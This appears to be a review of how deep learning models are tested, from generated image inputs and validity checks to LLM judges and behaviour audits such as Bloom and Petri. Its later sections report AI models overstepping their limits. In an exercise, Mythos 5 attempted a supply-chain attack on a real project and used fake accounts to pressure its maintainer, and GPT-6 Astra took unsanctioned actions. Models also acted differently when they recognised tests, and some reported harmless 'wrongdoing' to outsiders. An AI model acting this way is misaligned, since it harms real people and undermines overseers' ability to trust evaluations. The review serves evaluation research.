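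For each setting, the researchers looked for 25 digits on which a classifier's answer changed, and two people judged whether each was a valid example of its category. With no truncation, 11 of the 25 were valid. Setting ψ to 0.6 raised that number to 20 but lowered the average visual difference between valid pictures from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, truncation raised the number of valid pictures from 13 to 17 and reduced variety by about a tenth. On pictures of clothing, 23 of the 25 were valid without truncation, which left little room for improvement.

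An adaptive version lowers ψ for each code only as far as necessary. On digits, it used 161 codes to find 15 valid failures, while a fixed ψ of 0.6 used 455 codes to find 20. Its pictures were also the most varied. It didn't help on CIFAR-10. These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from 25 pictures per setting and two judges, but the basic pattern agrees with what Byun and colleagues assumed.

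Diffusion models, now a common way to generate pictures, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. Dunn and colleagues noted in 2021 that their method would work with any generator good enough to replace a GAN. Diffusion models take longer than GANs to generate each picture, which matters when a search needs hundreds of pictures to find one failure. Merabishvili and colleagues compare guidance, a setting in diffusion models, to truncation, but they left it to others to test whether it affects test inputs in the same way.

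Comparisons between generators therefore have to account for the resources each one uses as well as the quality of its tests. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, presented at the software-testing conference ICST in 2025, counts how many usable seeds each generator produces within the same budget and how many iterations it then needs to reach a misclassification. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares SINVAD with three other tools on classifiers of three sizes. Two of its four measures, the visual difference from the original and the size of the perturbation, suit tools that make small changes. If a tester treats low values as better, a tool scores worse on these measures for moving far from known examples, which is the purpose of unrestricted testing.

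### LATTE: one step towards another category

One of the newest tools, LATTE, goes back to starting from known pictures. Duan and colleagues encode a labelled picture, the seed, and a picture from some other category, the anchor. They divide the line between the two codes into ten equal parts and normally move three parts of the way:

z′ = z_seed + (3/10) · (z_anchor − z_seed)

If one number in the code is 2 for the seed and 8 for the anchor, it becomes 3.8. The tool then replaces each piece of the new code with the nearest entry in a fixed list of 512 learned pieces and decodes the result. The replacement keeps the code close to what the decoder can draw well. The tool does not search in the usual sense, because the classifier's output on one test does not affect the next. It varies the tests by using many anchors.

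Duan and colleagues tested six classifiers of digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet pictures with LATTE, SINVAD and Mimicry, a 2025 tool that searches StyleGAN codes for boundary pictures. With the same number of tests, LATTE changed the classifiers' answers 9 to 29% more often than Mimicry and 6 to 10 times as often as SINVAD. LATTE changed at least one answer for every seed, while SINVAD did so for 29 to 44% of seeds. On ImageNet, LATTE took about a quarter of Mimicry's time, excluding the time to train the generators.

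These changed answers may not be failures, because the correct label may have changed too. Moving further along the line changed more answers but also took the pictures further from their seeds, and after five parts they increasingly resembled the anchor. The researchers chose three parts as a compromise, using a separate vision network to measure how far each picture had moved. By that measure, LATTE's pictures stayed closer to their seeds than those of the other two tools, but this does not prove that they kept the same labels.

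Encoding and decoding alone also alter a picture slightly, so some of the changed answers may come from this and not from the step towards the anchor. A tester could check by decoding each seed's unchanged code and counting how often the answer changes.

LATTE's results suggest that staying fairly close to a known picture, in a space of features instead of pixels, is an efficient way to produce unstable answers. It is less clear whether this method finds faults like the castle-and-sky one. A step from a picture of a palace towards one of a castle changes everything that differs between those two pictures at once, so it is hard to tell which difference the classifier reacted to.

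### What a generator cannot draw

All these methods can test a classifier only on variation that the generator has learned. GANs are known to drop modes, meaning they leave out whole parts of their training data. If the generator never produces an image of a husky indoors, searching its codes won't show how the classifier handles one. Dunn and colleagues add that some kinds of variation may be impossible, even in principle, to express as changes to a generator's internal values. They recommend using the method only alongside others.

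They also defend it by arguing that a generator has to cover only enough variation to reveal some faults, and that the pictures do not have to look real. If a classifier recognises a crude drawing of a palace but calls it a castle once clouds appear, it is using the sky. Both points are sound when the search finds a failure, but they do not help interpret a search that finds nothing.

The experiment with planted faults may make this limitation look smaller than it is. BigGAN was trained on all of ImageNet, which includes palaces and castles under all kinds of sky. The faulty classifiers were trained on a few hundred selected pictures, so the generator could draw the combinations missing from that biased data. A developer whose pictures of castles all have cloudy skies would normally train the generator on those same pictures. That generator might still combine a castle with the clear sky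 it has seen over palaces, but it might instead learn to draw castles only under clouds, and then the tests would have the same gap as the classifier. Song and colleagues also gave their generator more training data than their classifiers, including the test pictures.

A tester can reduce this risk by using a generator trained on broader data than the model under test, or a simulator that lets the tester set the weather by hand. Neither is certain to include the missing variation, and a generator may have learned it badly, as with the distances in Mozumder and colleagues' driving scenes.

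## Which failures count against the model?

A poorly trained generator may produce an image that shows nothing recognizable. If a digit classifier labels a smear of grey pixels as a 4, it has not made a mistake, because the smear has no correct label. The classifier always outputs the category with the highest confidence, so it cannot reject the image.

Ordinary programs usually handle such inputs separately. A square-root function, for example, can check for negative numbers and return an error. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) describes this as dividing all possible inputs into a valid set and an invalid set, for which the program should return an error. Most networks have no error output, and they process meaningless inputs with largely the same neurons they use for digits. The paper suggests putting a validity check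 in front of the network. A meaningless picture would then be a fair test of the check, but still not of the network behind it.

### How many generated tests are invalid?

Dola and colleagues used DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic to generate tests for four classifiers of handwritten digits and four of house numbers. To check whether the tests were valid, they trained a variational autoencoder for each kind of picture, using the classifiers' training data. Such an autoencoder rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they called a test invalid if its reconstruction probability, a measure of how well the autoencoder can rebuild it, fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated ordinary test pictures from unrelated ones, using clothing for the digit autoencoder and CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles for the house-number autoencoder. At that threshold,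 the check wrongly rejected 0.3% of ordinary digits and 2.4% of ordinary house numbers.

The validity check rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, and 73 to 100% in the worst cases. It rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests. Of DeepXplore's tests on digits, it rejected more than 90% of those made by covering part of the picture with a rectangle, but less than 1% of those made by darkening small squares.

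These shares depend on the validity model as well as on the tests. The autoencoder rejected 36 to 46% of the digit tests from DLFuzz for three of the classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, rejected all of these tests when the researchers repeated the check.

The invalid tests also reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. That figure is inflated, because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. But it suggests that a tool designed to maximise coverage can do so by producing invalid tests.

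Dola and colleagues then added the reconstruction probability to DeepXplore's objective to steer the search toward valid failures. The search found 5.6 times as many valid failures on digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. But they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to decide which failures were valid, so the gain may be smaller by another standard of validity.

### Do validity checks agree with people?

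*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, by Riccio and Tonella, uses a different standard. An input is valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier, however realistic it looks.

Riccio and Tonella generated failing tests with five tools: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and the feature-changing method of Dunn and colleagues. Each tool made 100 tests from images of the digit 5 and 100 from house numbers showing a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet pictures of pizza. In all, 220 people judged the pictures, with two people judging each one, and the researchers dropped the pictures on which the two disagreed. They compared these judgements with two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. DAIV is the autoencoder method of Dola and colleagues.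 SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder but needs no examples of invalid pictures. It sets its threshold from the spread of reconstruction errors on the training data.

The automatic checks accepted 84% of the tests and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the pictures, so a check could agree with them often without being able to recognise an invalid one. From the published counts, we can work out how a rule that accepted every picture would have done:

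| Data set | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| House numbers | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Neither check beat that rule on any data set. Among the digit pictures on which both people agreed, DAIV rejected 138 that people had recognised as digits and accepted all 19 that people found meaningless. The backgrounds in MNIST are completely black, so both autoencoders treated a slightly grey background as unusual, while people ignored it. DeepXplore had turned some other digits almost entirely black or white, which made them meaningless to people, but an autoencoder can probably rebuild a nearly blank picture easily.

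On ImageNet, both checks accepted everything, including SINVAD pictures that people saw as incoherent patchworks. The training photographs are so varied that the autoencoders learned to rebuild almost any texture, whether or not the whole picture made sense.

These results cast doubt on the 42% figure as an estimate of how many tests are meaningless to people. In the later study, DAIV rejected about 60% of DLFuzz's digits, although the human judges recognised every digit they agreed on. The human study is also limited. It covers only one category per data set, and the two judges disagreed on about a quarter or more of the house-number pictures. Those pictures were dropped, which removed the borderline cases that are hardest for any check.

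A valid picture can also stop matching its original label. People judged 90% of SINVAD's house-number pictures valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8% of the reported failures were real. Across the five tools, an average of 38% of the valid house-number tests kept their label.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, a follow-up with newer generators, found similar losses. With the larger of two step sizes, a diffusion model produced 95 images of house numbers that a classifier got wrong. Two people agreed that 22 of them were valid, and only 4 of those kept the intended label. The same type of generator did much better on pizzas, where all 73 misclassified images were valid and 63 kept their label. So how many reported failures are real depends heavily on the subject of the images, even with the same type of generator.

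### Later attempts to automate the check

People still commonly inspect generated inputs by hand, according to Guo and colleagues. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues tried to reduce this work by combining 13 measures of how an altered picture differs from its original. A classifier learns from human judgements which combinations indicate an invalid picture, and a person judges any picture that the classifier labels with low confidence.

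The tests used altered CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of power-grid equipment in South Korea that a company had altered to imitate fog, rain and snow. Only 54% of the power-grid pictures were valid, so accepting every picture would have been wrong for 46% of them. Without the questions to people, the 13 measures together were on average 15% more accurate than an autoencoder alone, which supports the doubts about autoencoders on new data.

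To reach an accuracy of 96%, the full method needed people to label 19.5% of the power-grid pictures and 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The human labels count as correct in these figures, so the classifier was wrong on about 8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that it judged alone (4/51.2). After two trained labellers had removed the obviously bad power-grid pictures, company experts also had to check whether a cracked insulator was still cracked in the snow.

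People without such training often disagree about validity. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports a study in which 20 people rated failing ImageNet pictures from three tools. Their agreement was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged that 79% of the pictures from the paper's own tool kept their labels, compared with 46% and 29% for the other two. The 29% is for Mimicry, which the researchers ran with their own objective instead of its usual one, so it may do better as designed.

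The problem also affects models that take text and pictures together. In *VLTest* (2026), 78.8% of altered texts and 86.5% of altered pictures kept the expected answer before any filtering. If a tester altered both at once and the two kinds of error were independent, only about 68% of the tests would keep the expected answer.

### Does a test have to look real?

Dola and colleagues want tests to stay within the distribution of the training data. They argue that developers expect a network to generalise only to such inputs, and that people may stop using testing tools if they have to sort through many meaningless failures. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* is stricter about appearance, and calls even recognisable pictures arguably invalid if they look like cartoons. Dunn and colleagues require only that a picture be recognisable, as in their example of the crude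 palace that becomes a "castle" under clouds.

A toy classifier can test both positions. Suppose it computes the score

4s − 2c

where s is how clearly the building has the shape of a palace and c is how cloudy the sky is, both from 0 to 1. A positive score means "palace" and a negative one "castle". For an ordinary photograph of a palace, with s = 1, the score is 4 under a clear sky and 2 under full cloud, so the classifier is right both times. For a crude picture with s = 0.4, the score is 1.6 under a clear sky and −0.4 under cloud, so the clouds change the answer to "castle".

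The crude picture exposed a real fault, because the term −2c affects every picture, including the photographs that the classifier gets right. A tester who rejected the picture as unrealistic would have missed the fault. But the failure is no reason to expect errors on ordinary photographs of palaces, and in this example there are none. The fault would matter in use if, say, trees hid half of a real palace and lowered s to 0.4, and the tester now knows to look for such photographs.

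The argument from the crude picture depends on changing only the sky. If a generator also alters the towers, the towers may be what changed the classifier's answer. The classifier may also be so unsure about crude pictures that almost any change would alter its answer. The tester can check this by adding trees or people instead of clouds. With those controls, requiring test pictures to be recognisable seems better for finding faults. Tests still need to match the inputs a model will receive if they are used to estimate how often it will fail in use.

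### Why validity models reject rare inputs

A validity model like DAIV learns from the same pictures as the classifier. Dola and colleagues explain that a low probability means the training data had too few examples near that input. They treat this as a reason to reject the input, since the classifier may be inaccurate there, but a tester looking for failures could try the input for the same reason.

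A check with a low average error rate can still wrongly reject every input of one kind. In the road sign example, one sign in 10,000 is half covered by snow. A check that wrongly rejects 0.3% of valid pictures, as the autoencoder did with digits, rejects 30 signs in every 10,000. These could include all the snowy signs, which are more likely to be rejected than ordinary signs because they look unusual. Riccio and Tonella set SelfOracle to reject only 0.01% of ordinary pictures, but that is still one in 10,000, as many as there are snowy signs.

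A validity model trained on the castle classifier's biased data can have the same gap as a generator trained on that data. It might reject a picture of a castle under a clear sky, even though that picture would expose the classifier's fault.

Screening by the classifier's confidence can also remove useful starting points. Merabishvili and colleagues first kept generated digits only if the classifier labeled them correctly and with enough confidence. Their adaptive truncation found 15 valid failures, 12 of which came from digits that passed this screening only after truncation. The researchers explain that such digits tend to lie close to the classifier's boundaries.

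Testers can use a validity model more safely by having it rank which pictures people look at first, as Ghobari and colleagues do with uncertain ones, and by having people check a random sample of the pictures it rejects. If the sample contains recognisable pictures that share a feature, such as snow, the tester has found a gap in the validity check.

### From a thousand failures to a few faults

A tester must also group the valid failures before counting faults, usually by clustering the features that a standard image network extracts from each picture.

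Suppose two features are enough to describe each picture, and six failures lie at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (6, 6), (6, 7) and (9, 1). A simple algorithm joins any two pictures closer together than a set limit, along with everything already joined to them. With a limit of 1.5, it finds a group of three, a group of two and a single picture. With a limit of 6, the single picture joins the pair, leaving two groups. With a limit of 6.5, all six form one group. The same failures could therefore count as three faults, two or one. Some algorithms would ignore the single picture as noise, although it might be the only sign of a rare fault.

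The features also describe only how the pictures look, not why the model failed. If the castle classifier fails on castles by the sea and castles in forests, clustering may report two faults even if a clear sky caused both failures. It may also merge two faults that affect similar pictures. Someone still has to look at pictures from each group to find a likely cause. Riccio and Tonella cite a 2022 study by Attaoui and colleagues in which people found common causes at least as well from five pictures as from 10 to 15.

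Dunn and colleagues suggest that two failures indicate the same fault if the same fix would solve both, whether or not the failures look alike. They used this definition in their trials on adversarially trained classifiers, and the retraining check by Aghababaeyan and colleagues follows similar logic.

This definition also has a problem, because a network can be fixed in many ways. The earlier two-input classifier, with weights (1, −0.5), wrongly outputs "negative" for both (0.6, 1.4) and (0.5, 1.6). The small training step, which changed the weights to (1.06, −0.36), corrects the first but not the second, whose score is still about −0.05. The large step, which changed them to (1.3, 0.2), corrects both. The failures therefore count as two faults under the same-fix rule if the developer takes the small step, but as one if the developer takes the large step, even though we know the second weight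 causes both. In a large network, nobody can identify such a weight, so a count of faults only makes sense together with the method used to group or repair them.

### Are planted faults like real ones?

Mutation testing and the castle experiment both rely on planted faults, which may not resemble real ones. Humbatova and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of real deep learning faults, which allows some comparison between the two. Riccio and Tonella report that a test generator guided by planted faults exposed more real faults from this taxonomy than generators guided by neuron coverage or the model's confidence. This suggests that planted faults have enough in common with real ones to help find them, although neuron coverage is a weak baseline.

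Such a taxonomy can include only faults that somebody noticed and traced to a cause. A classifier's reliance on the sky may go unnoticed, so tools that do well on recorded faults may do worse on faults like it.

Ordinary training can cause faults like the ones that Dunn and colleagues planted. Riccio and Tonella cite a study by Tian and a different group of colleagues, which used human judges to show that such training can produce classifiers that identify an object by its surroundings. But each planted fault affected only two categories and used a feature that people could name, while real networks often rely on features that people can't name. So the rates at which Dunn and colleagues' tests revealed planted faults probably overstate how often a tester would recognise an unknown one.

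## How does testing work for language models and agents?

An image classifier outputs one label, which a tester can compare with the correct one. A language model writes text, and an agent, which is a language model that can run commands or use other software, takes a long series of actions. Many answers, or many ways of doing a task, may be acceptable. If A(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for the input x, a test fails when

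f(x) ∉ A(x)

Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can cause a failure on one run and not on the next. A model that fails on an input 20% of the time has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing five runs in a row.

Testers often want to know how a model behaves as well as how accurate it is. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers it significantly harder to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity than to find out what it can do.

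### Answers that a program can check

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of cybersecurity skill, an agent has to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a simulated network. A program compares the string the agent submits with the correct one. This oracle is exact and takes little compute, but it does not check how the agent got the flag.

Automatic scoring is less exact for other tasks. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) compared an automatic scorer's results with people's judgements of 200 runs by agents that use software tools to analyse data. The scorer and the people agreed on 96% of the runs. In the other eight, the scorer reported a failure where people saw a success. These false alarms made up a third of the 24 failures it reported.

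A scorer can also miss a failure if the agent reaches the right result by luck. *Hippo* (2026) uses an automatic judge to detect these lucky successes in agents that do tasks on websites. The judge agreed with people on 183 of 194 runs (94.3%), but on only 84.6% of the runs on a map site.

The tests themselves may be defective. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit of benchmarks for agents. Experts had already identified 24 issues in one of these benchmarks, BIXBench, and the audit found 17 to 20 of them, depending on which language model was used to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same issue.

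### Relations between conversations

Metamorphic relations can also be used to test language models because they don't require a list of acceptable answers. But when Cho and colleagues examined violations produced by paraphrases and other changes, about 40% were false alarms, partly because differently worded answers are hard to compare.

An agent's actions, such as whether it sent an email, are easier for a tester to compare than its wording. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), models working as agents inside fictional companies came across evidence of wrongdoing, and some tried to report it to outsiders. If harm was their reason for reporting, removing it should have changed what they did. But they sometimes tried to report the supposed wrongdoing even when it was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic concluded that these models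 were responding partly to the structure of the story.

### Language models as judges

No program can reliably check for flattery, or for an agent doing more than the user asked, so testers usually give the transcript and written criteria to another language model, called the judge. The judge also makes errors, so testers have to compare its verdicts with those of people.

As with the validity checks on pictures, a high percentage of agreement can mean little when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

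κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judge and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines an automatic detector of whether agents had verified their work. Of the 81 human labels, 75 were "no", so a detector that always answered "no" would agree with them 93% of the time. The agreement expected by chance (p_e) would also be 93%, so its kappa would be 0. The real detector had high raw agreement, but its kappa was only 0.29. Even that may be too high, because the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of the 90 runs reviewed, confirmed all of them in one step.

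A blind comparison is fairer. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had a person label 30 runs, ten for each of three automatic judges, without seeing the judges' verdicts. One judge agreed with the person on only seven of its ten runs. The researchers think the person had misread the criteria. That is possible, but it would mean the criteria were easy to misread. Ten runs are also too few to establish a judge's accuracy, since seven agreements out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 35% to 93%.

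### Bloom: from a description to a set of tests

Most of the image tests started from a labelled picture. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts from a written description of a behaviour, such as delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. The tester can optionally add sample transcripts.

Bloom uses a language model in each of its four stages. In the first, the model identifies what the behaviour being tested is and how it might appear in a conversation. In the second, it writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. For example, the user might believe in telepathic communication with a pet. In the third, a language model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools. It adapts to what the model under test does, and stops when the behaviour appears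 or the conversation reaches its maximum length. In the last stage, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and another model summarises the whole set of transcripts.

The main result is the elicitation rate:

(conversations with a score of at least 7) / (all conversations)

If five conversations score 2, 3, 8, 7 and 1, the rate is 40%, because only the 8 and the 7 count as showing the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, sabotage when instructed, self-preservation, and favouring themselves when acting as a neutral judge. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, 19,200 in all.

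The researchers tested whether Bloom detects what it is supposed to by planting ten behaviours, much as Dunn and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers. They instructed a model to show each behaviour, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared the judge's scores for that model with its scores for the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the instructed one.

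This trial was fairly easy because the researchers gave Bloom the same description of the behaviour that they had used to instruct the model. A developer looking for an unknown fault has no such description. The trial also doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. According to Bloom's automatic summaries, an ordinary model deliberately underperformed on research tasks in 14% of scenarios and showed concerning emotional engagement with users in 40%. Some of those cases may be real and others the judge's mistakes. People would have to label a random sample of the high-scoring conversations to tell the two apart.

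The closest available check compares judge models' scores with the researchers' own scores on 40 transcripts, chosen to cover the whole range of scores. The best of 11 judge models, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the second best had 0.75. Agreement was highest for very low and very high scores, which helps because the elicitation rate depends only on whether a score reaches 7. But the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' errors, so the comparison favours those two models.

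A low elicitation rate can also mean that the tester was weak. One test compared an ordinary model with one instructed to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. The instructed model scored only about one point higher when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points higher when other models did. The tester can affect rankings too. In tests of whether four Claude models favoured themselves, the order depended considerably on how much reasoning the testing model did, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every configuration.

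### Exploring with Petri

Bloom measures a behaviour the tester has already chosen, while Petri looks for behaviours the tester may not expect. In Petri, the tester describes a scenario in a few sentences, and a language model called the auditor acts it out with the model under test. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else, so it uses feedback much as a search algorithm does. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 aspects, such as whether the model deceived the user.

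In the 2025 trial, five models each served as both auditor and judge for 111 scenarios, so each of the 14 models under test took part in 555 conversations and received 2,775 scores. The trial revealed deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family, which is a reason to use several judges.

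The auditor can also cause the behaviour it is looking for. Early versions pressed models too hard or asked leading questions. In the tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing, an auditor might ask whether any authorities should know. If the model then contacted them, the test had measured whether it followed a hint rather than what it would do unprompted. Anthropic reduced such problems by rewriting the auditor's instructions, but says the balance remains imperfect.

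### Replaying an incident with controlled changes

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people install. It submitted the code to a stranger's project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

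In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code. They removed wording that falsely presented the maintainer as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the attack would affect real people.

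Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another model simulated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 continuations for each of nine numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

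If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, the clarifications should have lowered the attack rate. The original transcript alone could not have ruled out that explanation. The direct questions also let the researchers compare what a model says about an action with what it does. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

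The replays don't show whether better information at the start would have prevented the attack. By the time of the summary, the model had already posted a deceptive request to the maintainer, and the summary still listed the malicious code among the next steps. The starting point may matter a great deal. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Other models may be more willing to continue an attack than to begin one, although differences between the two set-ups could also explain the gap.

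A test that changes a single line of the instructions is easier to interpret. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested an OpenAI model in simulated exercises whose instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. The list did not include the public internet. In one version, they added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This was meant only to make the existing limits explicit, but the model took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. The original wording had therefore left room for the model to interpret the limits conveniently, and the four remaining cases are harder to excuse. The researchers had selected these ten scenarios because they produced the most misbehaviour in early tests, so neither rate applies to such exercises in general.

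Bloom would be a poor tool for comparing two tests that differ by exactly one word. Gupta and colleagues note that it generates each conversation from scratch, so it cannot guarantee that nothing else changes.

### Have the tests covered enough?

Coverage of a language model's neurons had been little studied when Guo and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2025, so there is little evidence on whether it predicts failures. The newer tools measure the variety of the test scenarios instead. One of them, Bloom, has a diversity setting. At 0.2, a set of 50 conversations consists of ten different scenarios and four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's automatic rating of a set's diversity rose with this setting. This supports the rating as a measure of variety but does not show that more varied sets reveal more faults.

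Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded Petri's library from 111 scenarios to 181. More scenarios give a tester more chances to find a problem, but their number alone does not measure thoroughness. Anthropic warns that a model's average score depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour being tested, a number it calls largely arbitrary.

A test of an agent may also end before the model has had a real opportunity to misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models (Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models, and others from OpenAI) through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the models' written reasoning in the runs where this did not happen.

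| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
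| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account, so it might do worse in an easier environment. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may also be too low. Testers of agents could therefore count the runs in which the model had a workable opportunity and turned it down, which is more informative than counting scenarios.

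### When a model recognises the test

A classifier processes a test picture like any other, but a language model may work out that it is being tested and act differently. If it infers that its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because nobody would be hurt, and the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it infers that someone is checking its conduct.

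Both problems affect the results in the table. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so some of its attacks might not have occurred in a real exercise. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. The newer Anthropic models raised this possibility far more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is better recognition of tests.

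The researchers count misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false, as Mythos 5 did during the July incident. They also report that OpenAI found signs that its models believed they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use.

Testers can try to make tests more realistic. In Petri 2.0, a second model checks each of the auditor's messages before it is sent and asks for a rewrite if the message seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote scenarios to remove obvious clues. The rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested fell by a median of 47% with both measures, 37% with the checker alone, and 22% with the rewritten scenarios alone. This rate counts only suspicions that the models put into words. Some clues have to stay, because a scenario may need to give the model unusual authority or access to secrets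 in order to test what it does with them.

In the more realistic scenarios, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that this was more likely due to some models not noticing the opportunities to misbehave than to better conduct. Those opportunities now came later and among more routine material.

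## What can be claimed about a model that has passed its tests?

If a search finds 200 failing inputs, at least 200 exist. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that assurance requires a reason to believe that at most a certain number exist, and a list of failures cannot provide that.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that a model has none, because the search may have been too weak to find them. A network that withstands the fast gradient sign method may still fail against a slower attack. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues reported that many models that had looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

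Testers can estimate an upper bound on how often the model fails by running it on a random sample of inputs from actual use. A mathematical proof can rule out failures within a defined set of inputs.

### What a clean random sample shows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. If a tester draws n inputs independently from that use, the chance that none of them fails is

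(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 inputs can therefore reject every failure rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper bound after n clean inputs is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one in a million inputs, the tester needs to run about three million inputs without a failure. The 95% describes the test procedure rather than the model, and means that if the true failure rate were above one in a million, a test of this size would finish without a failure at most one time in 20.

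The bound can be far above the true rate. The road-sign classifier in the earlier example misreads 2 signs in 100,000, so it would misread none of the pictures in most benchmarks of 10,000. The developers could then claim only that the rate is below 0.03%. For cars that read a million signs a day, that bound allows up to 300 misreadings a day, while the true rate produces about 20.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the first example, would fail at least once in 3,000 inputs about 78% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for planning a larger test that tolerates some failures:

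n ≥ (z_α √(p(1 − p)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the developer expects. The constants z_α and z_β depend on the risks the tester will accept of rejecting a good model and of passing a bad one, and both are 1.645 if each risk is 5%. With p₀ = 0.1% and p = 0.05%, the test needs about 31,500 inputs, more than ten times as many as the zero-failure test.

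These calculations assume that the inputs are independent. Suppose 3,000 video frames come from 30 drives, and the frames from each drive either all succeed or all fail. The tester then has only 30 independent results, so the upper bound is about 10%, not 0.1%.

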